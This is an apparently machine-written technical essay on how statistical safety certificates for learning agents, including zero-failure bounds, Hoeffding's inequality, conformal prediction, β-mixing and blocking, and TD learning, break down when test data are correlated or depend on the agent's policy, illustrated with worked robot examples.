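# Safety certificates for learning agents whose data are correlated and depend on their policy

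## What a safety certificate states and where it assumes independent data

A probabilistic safety certificate bounds how often a system fails, based on a limited number of tests. It has the form "with confidence at least 1 − δ over the data, the probability of failure is at most ε." Surgeons use such bounds to judge how common a complication might be when none of their patients has had it yet. Researchers now compute these certificates for robot controllers in simulation and for language models.

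Most textbook derivations assume that test results are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each data point is a separate draw from the same distribution. A learning agent's data seldom meet this assumption, because they arrive in sequence and depend on the agent's earlier actions, and the agent behaves differently once it has learned from them.

### The two probabilities

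The limit ε is the largest share of many future trials in which the agent may fail, and δ accounts for the chance that the test data are misleading. Suppose an agent fails in 2% of trials and a tester runs 100 of them. The chance of seeing no failures is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so roughly one tester in eight would see a spotless record. A method of issuing certificates has confidence 1 − δ if such misleading samples produce a false certificate at most a fraction δ of the time. Seldin (2026) points out in *Machine Learning*, a university textbook, that this probability is over the sample and not over the true failure rate, which is fixed but unknown. A 95% certificate therefore does not mean that this particular agent is safe with probability 95%.

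In learning theory, guarantees with the same two-level form are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls a class of prediction rules learnable if some algorithm, given enough data from any distribution, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a rule whose expected loss is within ε of the best in the class. In this definition, ε is a distance from the best available rule, not a failure rate, but δ has the same meaning as in a safety certificate.

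A certificate also has to specify what counts as a failure and how many attempts it covers. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests in which an AI agent tries a dangerous multi-step task from several prepared milestones. Suppose the agent makes ten attempts from each of four milestones and none succeeds. If each failed attempt returns the agent to the start, the paper's analytic bound limits the chance that it ever completes the task to 1% over 169 attempts, at 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same test results cover only 10 attempts.

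### A record without failures

The simplest certificate comes from a series of trials with no failures. If the agent fails with probability p in each of n trials, it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, set this probability equal to δ and solve for p. The upper limit is 1 − δ^(1/n), since any larger p would produce no failures with probability below δ. For δ = 0.05 and n above about 30, the limit is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 2.996. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report no complications. At this δ, a thousand trials without a failure certify a failure rate of at most about 0.3%.

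The same formula is now used for AI systems. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies it to controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) and finds that about 45 clean episodes suffice for a 5% limit at 90% confidence. For language models, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers benchmarks of adversarial prompts. At 95% confidence, 520 prompts without a harmful answer give a limit of 0.57%, and 299 are enough for a limit of 1%. Excluding rare failures takes many more trials, about three million clean ones for a limit of one in a million. Kaur also calculates that 520 clean prompts barely distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000, because a clean record is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower.

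In this derivation, multiplying the n factors together relies on independence. Using the same p in every factor relies on a fixed distribution, and so does taking p as the failure rate in the future use that the certificate covers.

Suppose a warehouse robot has a fault that makes it fail every trial on one day in twenty and none on other days. A tester who runs all the trials on a single day has a 95% chance of seeing no failures, whether there are 10 trials or 10,000. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, but over a year the robot fails 5% of its trials. With 1,000 trials, the procedure therefore issues a false certificate 95% of the time, when it should do so at most 5% of the time.

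### Hoeffding's bound

When some trials fail, or when the result is a score between 0 and 1, a standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality. It limits how far the average X̄ of n independent results can fall below their true mean μ. Seldin's proof starts from an exponential. For any λ > 0, the average falls short by at least w exactly when e^(λΣ(μ−Xᵢ)) reaches e^(λnw). Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level) then gives the first step below:

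P(μ − X̄ ≥ w) ≤ e^(−λnw) · E[∏ e^(λ(μ−Xᵢ))]
= e^(−λnw) · ∏ E[e^(λ(μ−Xᵢ))]
≤ e^(−λnw + nλ²/8)

The last line uses Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds each factor by e^(λ²/8) for results between 0 and 1. The bound is smallest at λ = 4w, where it equals e^(−2nw²). Setting this equal to δ gives the width w = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With confidence 1 − δ, the failure rate is therefore at most the observed rate plus w.

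For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the width is 0.039, and halving it takes four times as many trials. An agent that failed 12 times in 1,000 trials gets a limit of 5.1%. For an agent with no failures, the limit is 3.9%, thirteen times the zero-failure rule's limit, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest spread that results between 0 and 1 can have.

The second line of the derivation uses independence to turn the expectation of a product into a product of expectations. Seldin warns that the proof fails without this step, and adds that one can construct dependent results whose average never approaches the mean. The warehouse robot's results on a single day are an example. The inequality allows each result to have its own distribution, and bounds the distance between the average of the results and the average of their means. A fixed distribution is needed to interpret the average of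 the means as a single failure rate that will still hold tomorrow.

Hoeffding's bound also holds for some dependent data, such as cases that a tester draws from a finite list without replacement. These draws depend on one another, but a run of high values leaves lower ones in the list, so later draws tend to pull the average back.

### Split conformal prediction

A robot that shares a corridor with people needs a margin around its forecast of where each person will be. Split conformal prediction uses held-out data to set such a margin for any forecasting model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the procedure. One fits the model on part of the data and uses the remaining n points for calibration. Each calibration point gets a nonconformity score, which is larger the worse the point fits the model. The score could be, for instance,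 the distance between the forecast and the actual position. With the scores sorted from smallest to largest, the threshold is the one of rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where α is the acceptable rate of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new case, the prediction set contains every outcome whose score is at most the threshold.

With 99 calibration points and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Setting α = 0.05 requires at least 19 points. With fewer, the threshold's rank exceeds the number of points, so the prediction set must contain every possible outcome.

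The set covers the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α if the n calibration points and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they have the same joint distribution in any order. With 99 calibration points, the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks (ties aside). It lies within the threshold if its rank is 90 or lower, which happens with probability 90/100. This argument does not multiply probabilities or require independence. A bad model makes the sets large but does not affect the guarantee. As *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) stresses, coverage depends on the exchangeability of calibration and test scores, not on whether the model is correct.

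Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than i.i.d. Draws without replacement are exchangeable, and so are the warehouse robot's trials within one day. Another trial that day belongs to the same exchangeable sequence, but a trial next week does not. Exchangeable points all have the same distribution, so the calibration scores must have the same distribution as the scores in use. Where this holds only roughly, a slightly weaker guarantee may be acceptable. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) lowers the coverage target to 1 − α − η, where η is a small penalty.

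Coverage is also a weaker statement than a certificate, because it contains one probability instead of two. The figure 1 − α is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases, so a tester with an unlucky calibration set can get a threshold that misses more often than α. For i.i.d. data, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the coverage from a given calibration set falls short of 1 − α by Δ or more with probability at most e^(−2nΔ²), which is Hoeffding's expression again. With 1,000 calibration points and α = 0.1, this gives a certificate with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.139. Exchangeability alone is not enough for this result, because the quantiles of the calibration scores then need not approach the true quantiles.

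### Three ways in which an agent's data differ

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses actions from what it has observed. For example, a commuter's policy might be to take the bus when it rains and walk otherwise. A Markov chain is a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. In a simple Markov chain model of the weather, a dry day is followed by a wet one with probability 0.1, and a wet day by a dry one with probability 0.3. The stationary distribution of a chain is the set of proportions that one more step leaves unchanged. In this model, it is a quarter of days wet and three quarters dry. A martingale difference is an error term whose expected value is zero given everything observed so far. A gambler's gain on the toss of a fair coin is a martingale difference, even if the gambler sets each stake based on earlier tosses.

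An agent with a fixed policy can still produce correlated data, because each situation depends on the last. If a wet day in the weather model stands for a failure, the long-run failure rate is 25%. Eleven independent trials would all be free of failures with probability 0.75^11, or 4%, so the zero-failure rule certifies a rate below 24% after eleven trials without a failure. In the weather model, eleven dry days in a row have probability 0.75 × 0.9^10, or 26%. The certificate is false six times as often as it would be with independent trials, although the long-run failure rate is the same.

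Independence can also fail because the agent or its tester chooses which data to collect. Seldin observes that a learning agent builds its own training set, and an action it never tries yields no data. The agent or its tester may also decide when to stop. Suppose a tester wants 59 clean trials in a row, enough to put an upper limit of just under 5% on the failure rate, and starts afresh after every failure. An agent that fails 5% of the time passes any one attempt with probability 4.8%, but the probability that it passes within 14 attempts is one half. *CORE-RL* suggests adding test episodes only while certification still looks feasible. Checking the results early does no harm if a check can only end the test without a certificate, but the chances of error accumulate if the tester can also issue a certificate at each check.

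Bounds that hold at every stopping time avoid the problem, and they need not be wide. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses one on 5,001 recorded sessions of AI agents to put an upper limit on the probability of a kind of failure that nobody has yet seen. On those data, the bound was tighter than a standard one that is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance.

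Choosing among agents on the same test data similarly weakens the guarantee. If a developer picks the best of 100 versions after 1,000 trials of each, the error probability has to cover all 100, and Hoeffding's width grows from 0.039 to 0.062. This wider bound holds only if the developer fixed the list of versions before looking at the results. Wang and colleagues, who study agents that revise themselves, also warn that guarantees may fail when selection depends on the validation data and nobody corrects for it.

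The policy may also change between calibration and use. In Seldin's example, a network operator predicts congestion on a link from past traffic, then reroutes traffic because of the prediction, which makes the prediction wrong. More data from before the change do not help, because their average converges to the failure rate under the old conditions. Kaur therefore lists "distributional validity", the match between test inputs and deployment, as a requirement separate from sample size. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call their version the transport assumption, and their audit does not test it. It requires that the agent's chance of success at each step in deployment, after any history, not exceed the chance measured in the test.

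This condition is demanding, but a limit on the average success probability would not be enough. In their counterexample, a single hidden coin toss determines whether all of an agent's attempts succeed or all fail. If the probability of success is 0.1, the agent completes a two-step task in two attempts with probability 0.1. If the attempts were independent, that probability would be 0.01.

A method that fixes one of these faults may not fix the others. Blocking keeps only stretches of a run that are far enough apart to be nearly independent, but they all still come from the old policy. Bounds for martingale differences hold even when the agent chooses its next sample based on earlier results, but they do not convert results under one policy into results under another. Importance weighting makes that conversion by counting each old result more or less heavily according to how likely the new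 policy was to take the same action, though the simplest error bounds for the weighted average assume independent runs. The cases below therefore start with correlation under a fixed policy, then cover data that the agent chose, and end with policies that change after the data were collected.

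## One long run under a fixed policy

In a simple example, a delivery robot runs a fixed policy and is either safe or failing at each time step. Its state follows a two-state Markov chain, and in the long run it fails 1% of the time. Failures persist because a stuck robot tends to stay stuck. The chain's second eigenvalue, λ, measures this persistence, and the correlation between states k steps apart is λ^k. With λ = 0.98, a safe robot begins to fail with probability 0.0002 per step, and a failing one recovers with probability 0.0198. Failures therefore last about 50 steps on average, separated by safe stretches that average about 5,000 steps.

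A tester watches the robot for 10,000 steps. The first step is safe with probability 0.99, and after a safe step, the next is safe with probability 0.9998. The run has no failures with probability 0.99 × 0.9998^9,999, or about 13%. When that happens, the zero-failure rule gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, although the true rate is 1%, 33 times as high. If the steps were independent, a robot with this failure rate would complete the run without a failure with probability below 10^−43.

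Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study the same problem in safety-critical software, where a sequence of similar inputs can set off a cluster of failures. Their model is a two-state chain with failure rate x, in which one failure follows another with probability r. A run of n tests is clean with probability

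(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − r)x/(1 − x))^(n−1)

If r equals x, this reduces to (1 − x)^n, the same as for independent tests. If r is 1, it equals 1 − x however long the test is, as with the warehouse robot whose fault lasts all day.

A tester who knows λ can get a correct certificate from this formula. Because 1 − r = (1 − x)(1 − λ), the probability of a clean run is (1 − x)(1 − (1 − λ)x)^(n−1). For the delivery robot, this probability falls to 5% at an upper limit of x = 1.5%, which is fifty times the limit from the zero-failure rule.

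### Effective sample size

The average of n independent outcomes has variance p(1 − p)/n, where p is the failure rate. In the chain, every pair of steps k apart adds a covariance of p(1 − p)λ^k. Summing over all pairs multiplies the variance by nearly

1 + 2(λ + λ² + λ³ + …) = (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) = 99

The 10,000 steps thus give an estimate of the failure rate about as precise as 101 independent trials would. The standard error of the observed rate is about one percentage point, as large as the failure rate itself.

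This effective sample size describes the precision of an average, and the same run is equivalent to a different number of independent samples when used for other purposes. A clean run of 10,000 steps supports the same limit as 201 clean independent trials, because the exact formula is close to (1 − x)^201. Proofs that need nearly independent data points often give much lower counts. Gahtan and Bronstein (2025), in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, consider about 18,000 overlapping windows from a time series with autocorrelation 0.8. These are equivalent to 2,000 independent examples under the variance formula, but the spacing their proof requires leaves only about 230, partly because each window spans 32 steps and shares most of its data with its neighbours.

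### The β-mixing coefficient and the blocking lemma

The exact formula applies only to two-state chains. A more general method needs a measure of dependence that works for any process. Take an event at least k steps in the future, and compare its probability given the whole past with its probability when the past is unknown. The β-mixing coefficient is the largest such difference over all future events, averaged over pasts:

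β(k) = E[ sup over A of |P(A | past) − P(A)| ]

A process is β-mixing if β(k) goes to zero as k grows. *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) also covers a stricter coefficient, φ(k), which uses the worst past instead of averaging over pasts. For the delivery robot, φ(k) is 50 times as large as β(k), because the worst past ends in a failure and such pasts are rare.

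For a two-state chain, β(k) has a closed form that follows from a formula for Markov chains in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022). If the robot is failing now, the probability that it is failing k steps later is p + (1 − p)λ^k. If it is safe now, that probability is p − pλ^k. These probabilities differ from p by (1 − p)λ^k and pλ^k. Averaging the two differences, weighted by the long-run shares of time spent failing (p) and safe (1 − p), gives β(k) = 2p(1 − p)λ^k.

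Blocking uses this coefficient to treat parts of a run as if they were independent. Mohri and Rostamizadeh attribute the technique to Bernstein's work of 1927 and quote the modern lemma from a 1994 paper by Yu. Take μ blocks from a run, separated by gaps of at least k steps, and any quantity h between 0 and M that depends only on these blocks. Now imagine μ independent blocks, each with the same distribution as its counterpart in the run. The lemma limits the difference between the two expected values:

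|E[h(blocks from the run)] − E[h(independent blocks)]| ≤ (μ − 1) · M · β(k)

The proof replaces blocks with independent copies one at a time, starting with the last. The earlier blocks end at least k steps before the last one, so conditioning on them shifts its distribution by at most β(k) on average, and replacing it changes the expected value of h by at most Mβ(k). The same argument applies to the second-to-last block, since the last block's copy does not depend on it. After μ − 1 replacements all the blocks are independent, and the expected value of h has changed by at most (μ − 1)Mβ(k).

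For a safety test, each block can be a single step, and h can be 1 if all the retained steps are clean and 0 otherwise. Keeping one step in 250 of the delivery robot's run leaves 40 steps. If all 40 are clean, the zero-failure rule gives an upper limit of 7.2%. With p = 0.01, β(250) is about 0.00013, so the lemma adds 39 × 0.00013, or about half a percentage point, to the 5% chance of error.

A shorter gap between retained steps lowers the limit but raises the chance of error. Keeping one step in 100 would leave 100 steps and lower the limit to 3.0%, but the lemma would then add 26 percentage points to the chance of error. The retained steps also miss much of the run. When one step in 250 is kept, a typical failure spell has only about a one-in-five chance of including a retained step.

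The 0.5% penalty also depends on the true failure rate of 1%, which the tester doesn't know. A certificate has to be valid at every failure rate, so a cautious tester would replace 2p(1 − p) with its largest possible value, one half. The penalty for 40 steps then rises to 12.5%. Keeping one step in 400 reduces the penalty to 0.4%, but leaves only 25 steps and a limit of 11.3%. The lemma is pessimistic in this example. At a true failure rate of 7.2%, all 40 retained steps would be clean with probability 5.1%, while the lemma gives an upper bound of 8.3%.

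In *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, Poudel (2026) avoids any noticeable penalty by making the blocks long enough that β is at most 1/n. For the delivery robot, this means blocks of 691 steps, and the run contains 14 of them. The table compares the limits a tester can draw from the same clean run, before adding any penalty from the blocking lemma.

| Method | Equivalent independent trials | Upper limit on the failure rate |
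|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure rule, ignoring correlation | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| Exact two-state formula with λ known | 201 | 1.5% |
| Variance formula with λ known | 101 | 2.9% |
| One step in 250 | 40 | 7.2% |
| One step in 400 | 25 | 11.3% |
| Poudel's block length | 14 | 19% |

All the methods below the first row need information from outside the test. The tester must know that the process is stationary, or close to it, and must have an upper bound on β at the chosen gap. The positions of the retained steps must not depend on the results. An error in λ can change the penalty greatly. If λ were 0.998 instead of 0.98, failure spells would last about 500 steps, and the penalty for retaining 40 steps spaced 250 apart would be 47% instead of 0.5%.

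### Conformal prediction from one run

Correlation also affects the margins that split conformal prediction puts around a robot's forecasts, because the scores from a single run are generally not exchangeable. Oliveira and colleagues prove that the standard procedure still works for stationary β-mixing data, with a loss of coverage η. Only their proof uses blocks, so a user runs the same algorithm as for independent data. The loss has three parts: a sampling error that grows with the sum of the β coefficients, a small probability of exceeding that error, and a term for the dependence between the training data and the test point. If β(k) falls fast enough, the sampling error shrinks at the same rate as for independent data.

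In simulations with a 90% coverage target, coverage fell only slightly short until the dependence became extreme. The model predicted each value from the previous 11. For a two-state chain observed with a little noise, average coverage over 10,000 simulations stayed above 89% even under strong dependence. It fell below 88% only when the chain repeated its previous state with a probability above 0.999. For an autoregressive process, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the last plus new noise, coverage was above 89% for multiples up to 0.99 but dropped to 81% at 0.999 and 77% at 0.9999. On minute-by-minute returns for the euro, Brent crude oil and the S&P 500 in 2021, coverage was slightly below 90%.

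One reason for these good results may be that the scores are forecast errors. When an autoregressive process is forecast well, the error is mostly new noise, which is independent from step to step even if the process itself moves slowly. By contrast, a failure by the delivery robot at one step makes a failure at the next very likely. The simulated figures are also averages over many runs. Oliveira and colleagues prove a separate bound, with its own confidence level, for the coverage within a single run.

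In *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data*, Zheng and Proutiere (2024) build the blocks into the algorithm by thinning the data, calibrating on one point in K and discarding the rest. Their results use the mixing time, t_mix, which is the number of steps after which the probability of any event is within 1/4 of its stationary value, whatever the starting state. For the delivery robot it is 69 steps. Without thinning, their bound on the coverage error is of order √(t_mix · ln n / n). With the best K, which is of order t_mix · ln n, the bound falls to order t_mix/(n · ln n). For a chain with the robot's mixing time and n = 10,000 calibration points, these bounds are 25 percentage points and less than 0.1 percentage points, leaving out constants. Neither bound requires the process to start in its stationary distribution.

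The measured benefit of thinning was much smaller than the difference between the bounds. Zheng and Proutiere tested the method with and without thinning on a random walk around a ring of 20 positions, an autoregressive process with coefficient 0.9, and real exchange rates and electricity prices. Thinning gave somewhat higher coverage in the simulations, but with enough data both versions came close to the target. On the real data, the two versions performed almost equally well. When few calibration points remained, thinning made the prediction sets too large because the threshold's rank has to be a whole number. Zheng and Proutiere correct for this by adjusting the target.

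Lee and Matni (2024), in *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction*, prove a guarantee with two probabilities, as in a certificate. With confidence 1 − δ over the recorded run, the expected loss on a new draw from the stationary distribution is at most ε + γ. The loss could be, for example, 1 when the true outcome lies outside the prediction set and 0 otherwise. Their proof divides a run of T steps into s interleaved subsamples. Each contains m = T/s points, spaced s steps apart. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to each subsample, at the cost of a penalty for the remaining dependence. For losses between 0 and 1, the extra error is

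γ = √( ln( s / (δ − Tβ(s)) ) / m )

This uses every step of the run, and the algorithm itself uses no blocks, but the bound must hold for all s subsamples at once. For a process that mixes like the delivery robot, with δ = 0.05 and 10,000 steps, γ is at least 0.66 for every choice of s, which makes the guarantee almost worthless. Reducing γ to 0.05 takes about three million steps. Lee and Matni's paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how far the actual error lies below this bound.

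The second theorem drops the mixing condition and concerns the next step of the same run. The differences between each loss and its expected value given the past form a martingale difference sequence. With 10,000 equally weighted steps and δ = 0.05, the statistical error is about 0.05. A second error term measures how much the expected loss at the next step differs from the average expected loss at the earlier steps. Estimating this term requires further assumptions about how quickly the process can change.

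The two theorems concern different quantities, the chance of failure at the next step and the long-run failure rate. After a run with no failures, the delivery robot fails at the next step with probability 0.02%, below the 0.03% limit from the zero-failure rule, but its long-run failure rate is 1%. Mohri and Rostamizadeh draw the same distinction for learning algorithms. They note that earlier studies assumed test points were independent of the training run, even when the aim was to predict the next values of that run.

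### Estimating the mixing time from the run

A tester who does not know the mixing time can sometimes estimate it from the test data. *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015) gave the first procedure that computes a confidence interval for the mixing time from one run without knowing any of the chain's parameters. The procedure works for reversible chains with finitely many states. A chain is reversible if a stationary run has the same statistical properties forwards and backwards. All two-state chains are reversible, but many models of moving robots are not.

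The procedure estimates the chain's spectral gap g, which for the delivery robot is 1 − λ = 0.02, and the share of time π that the chain spends in its rarest state. Together they bracket the mixing time:

(1/g − 1) · ln 2 ≤ t_mix ≤ (1/g) · ln(4/π)

For the robot, these limits are 34 and 300 steps, on either side of the true value of 69.

The amount of data needed depends on the quantities being estimated. In their first analysis, Hsu and colleagues showed that a run of order 1/(πg³) is enough to estimate the gap to within a constant factor. For the robot, that is 12.5 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. A later paper with the same title, *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (2017), lowered the requirement to order 1/(πgε²) for a relative error of ε. For an error of 50%, that is 20,000 steps, twice the length of the test.

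No estimator can avoid the dependence on the rarest state. Hsu and colleagues prove that for a run of at most 1/(4π) steps, every estimator of the gap fails on some two-state chain whose rarer state has a share of at least π. On that chain, the estimate is wrong by 1/8 or more with probability at least 3/8, even though the chain mixes quickly.

A second robot shows why. It also enters the failing state with probability 0.0002 per step, but its failures last 50,000 steps on average instead of 50, so in the long run it fails 91% of the time. If both robots start in the safe state, each has a 13.5% chance of producing a clean run of 10,000 steps. The two clean records have the same distribution, because the robots differ only in how long they take to recover, and a clean run includes no recovery. The second robot's mixing time is far longer, but a tester with only a clean record cannot tell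 which robot produced it.

This makes the certificate circular, because to conclude from a clean run that failures are rare, the tester needs a bound on how long failures last, and a clean run contains no failures from which to estimate one. A run can be long compared with the mixing time and still contain no failures. The first robot's test covers 145 of its mixing times, yet 13% of such tests include no failure.

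Hsu and colleagues' interval handles this correctly by estimating the transitions out of each state separately. The precision of each estimate depends only on the number of visits to that state, so the interval stays wide while any state has few visits. For chains that aren't reversible, the most direct extension of their method gives an interval whose width shrinks like n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the length of the run and d is the number of states. With ten states, halving the width would take about a million times as much data.

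Additional access to the system can remove this circularity. If a tester can place the robot in a failing state, a hundred such starts are enough to estimate roughly how long recovery takes. Hsu and colleagues note that mixing times are much easier to test when one can sample transitions from any chosen state. Simulators usually allow this, but the tester has to know which states to choose, so the method doesn't cover unknown kinds of failure.

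Poudel's results on financial data illustrate the problem with real examples of rare regimes. He models markets as switching between calm periods and crises, and compares a model's training error with its later error across 25 years of global stock indices. A penalty based on the actual share of crises in the later period had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the increase in error. A penalty estimated from the training period alone had no significant correlation with it. The training data helped to recognise crises, but not to predict how much of the later period they would take up.

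In Salako and Zhao's Bayesian method, the assessor specifies a prior distribution for the failure rate and a probability that successive tests are positively correlated. A theorem then gives the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs after a series of tests without failures. Suppose that the prior spreads the failure rate evenly between 0 and 10%, and that the assessor wants to show that it is below 1%. After 1,000 tests without failures, the theorem gives more than 99.99% confidence if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, but only 50% if the assessor assigns a 1% probability to positive correlation.

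Under the same beliefs, more clean tests then lower the guaranteed confidence, from about 74% after 300 tests to 9% after 10,000. The worst case consistent with the doubt is a system with r = 1, whose first outcome repeats forever. If its failure rate is just above 1%, such a system produces a clean record of any length with probability about 99%. An independent system needs an extremely low failure rate to be likely to pass 10,000 tests, and such rates have little prior weight. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports the related result that a clean record can support less confidence than one with some failures. A record that contains both outcomes rules out a system that always repeats its first one.

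These numbers are worst cases, and an assessor with reason to rule out very long failure spells could justify less pessimistic ones. But the worst cases show that even a small doubt about independence can outweigh a large number of tests.

### When slow mixing makes learning easier

Correlation does not always reduce the information in a run. Suppose a robot's distance from the centre of its lane follows x′ = ax + w, where x′ is the next value of x, a is between 0 and 1, and w is fresh noise with variance 1. The closer a is to 1, the longer the robot takes to return to the centre and the more slowly the process mixes. The least-squares estimate of a from n steps has the error

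Σ xw / Σ x²

The new noise is independent of the current position, so each product xw is a martingale difference. The products are therefore uncorrelated, and their sum has variance n times the average of x². The denominator is close to n times the same average. Dividing the variance of the sum by the square of the denominator gives the variance of the error, which is about 1/n divided by the average of x². The stationary variance of x is 1/(1 − a²), so the error variance is about (1 − a²)/n, which shrinks as a approaches 1. Slow mixing lets the robot drift further from the centre, and larger displacements make a easier to estimate when the noise has a fixed size. Self-normalised martingale bounds on ratios of this kind give finite-sample confidence intervals.

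The average position, by contrast, has a standard error of about 1/((1 − a)√n), which grows without limit as a approaches 1. The table gives both errors for a run of 10,000 steps. Its last column gives the relative error in the long-run variance, 1/(1 − a²), that results from uncertainty about a. This variance determines how often the robot strays far from the centre.

| a | Standard error of a | Standard error of the mean | Error in the long-run variance |
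|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.0044 | 0.10 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 0.0014 | 1.0 | 14% |
| 0.999 | 0.0004 | 9.5 | 45% |

Simchowitz and colleagues extended the first result to linear systems with several variables in *Learning Without Mixing* (2018). *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) explains that using mixing arguments directly would multiply the squared error by about 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the size of the system matrix and corresponds to a. The 2018 bound does not contain this factor and improves as ρ approaches 1.

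Their argument works only if the errors are martingale differences, which requires the true system to belong to the class of models that the learner considers. If the lane robot also responded to its position two steps ago, a model that uses only the latest position would leave errors that are correlated over time. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement for learning with squared error in many classes of models, including linear regression and finite lists of candidates. The main term in its bound depends on the variance of the errors, including any correlation between them. The mixing time appears only in terms that shrink faster as n grows, so a slowly mixing process needs more data before the main term dominates.

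They obtain this by combining blocking with Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance of the results as well as their range. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range, and the sum over a block of k steps can range k times as widely as a single result. In Bernstein's inequality, that range affects only a term of order k/n, and the main term depends on the variance. If a cautious analyst groups 10 million independent outcomes with a failure rate of 1% into blocks of 250, Hoeffding's inequality gives a width of 0.6 percentage points at 95% confidence, and Bernstein's gives 0.02. With only 10,000 outcomes, the widths are 19 and 10 points, and nearly all of Bernstein's width comes from the k/n term.

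The gain is smaller for the delivery robot's failure rate. The robot's failures are correlated, so the variance of a block is up to 99 times as large as with independent steps. Bernstein's width for 10 million steps is about 0.12 points, still well below Hoeffding's 0.6. Ziemann and colleagues' analysis removes the extra loss from cautious blocking, but the correlation between failures stays in the main term because it is a property of the process.

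Slow mixing can also accompany better results in experiments on neural networks. Gahtan and Bronstein trained forecasting models on simulated series with different autocorrelations and measured the gap between training and test error. When they compared series of the same length, stronger dependence appeared to widen the gap. When they instead chose lengths that made the effective sample sizes equal, they found settings in which stronger dependence went with a smaller gap. The more dependent series had more raw data in this second comparison, so the result does not show that correlation is harmless.

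One-step forecasts benefit more from learning without mixing than any other safety quantity. For the lane robot, the forecast error due to uncertainty about a is the error in a multiplied by the current position. Its typical size is 1/√n for every a, because the error in a shrinks by the same factor as the typical position grows. A controller that needs a safety margin for the next step can therefore learn its model from one slowly mixing run almost as well as from independent data.

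Long-run failure rates and average costs lack this advantage, and finite-time bounds for value estimation usually require a mixing condition. Computing the long-run rate from a well-estimated model does not avoid the difficulty. At a = 0.999, the standard error of a is only 0.0004, but the long-run variance is so sensitive to a that its estimate is uncertain by 45%.

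## Error bounds for temporal-difference learning and Q-learning

Many reinforcement learners estimate the value of each state, which is the expected sum of future rewards. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes a reward k steps later count γ^k as much as an immediate one. If the reward is 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise, and the run ends at the first failure, the value of a state is the probability that an agent starting there fails before a random stop, which comes with probability 1 − γ after each step. With γ = 0.99, the safe state of the delivery robot has a value of 1.96%, which is the chance that the robot fails before a stop that comes after 100 steps on average.

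If an estimate is within e of the true value with confidence 1 − δ, a certificate can use the estimate plus e as an upper limit. The theorems below concern runs that continue after a failure. The value (1.99% for the robot) then counts every failure, so it is at least the discounted chance of a failure.

### The TD(0) update

Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the values of a fixed policy from the transitions in a run. Its simplest form, TD(0), often describes each state s by a short list of features φ(s) and estimates its value as φ(s)ᵀθ, where θ is a list of adjustable weights. After a move from s_t to s_{t+1} with reward r_t, the update is

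θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α · [r_t + γφ(s_{t+1})ᵀθ_t − φ(s_t)ᵀθ_t] · φ(s_t)

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate for s_t and a newer one, built from the reward and the estimate for the next state. The step size α sets how far the weights move.

Two consecutive updates share the state s_{t+1}, which ends one transition and begins the next. The weights θ_t also depend on all earlier states. If the robot has been stuck for 20 steps, the last 20 updates all changed the estimate for the failing state, and the next transition will probably start there too. With i.i.d. transitions, θ_t is independent of the new transition, so a proof can hold θ_t fixed and average over that transition, and the errors are martingale differences. In a single run the two are dependent, so this average is biased.

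Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, prove bounds for both settings. Let θ* be the weights to which TD(0) converges, and θ̄ the average of the weights over T updates with step size 1/√T. The expected squared error in the values, averaged over states by their long-run shares, is at most

i.i.d. transitions: (‖θ₀ − θ*‖² + 2σ²) / ((1 − γ)√T)
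single run: (‖θ₀ − θ*‖² + G²(9 + 12m)) / (2(1 − γ)√T)

Here σ² is the mean squared size of an update at θ*, G is an upper limit on the size of any update, and m is the number of steps the chain needs to come within 1/√T of its stationary distribution. Both bounds shrink like 1/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor that comes from m. Step sizes tuned to the features improve the rate to about 1/T in both settings.

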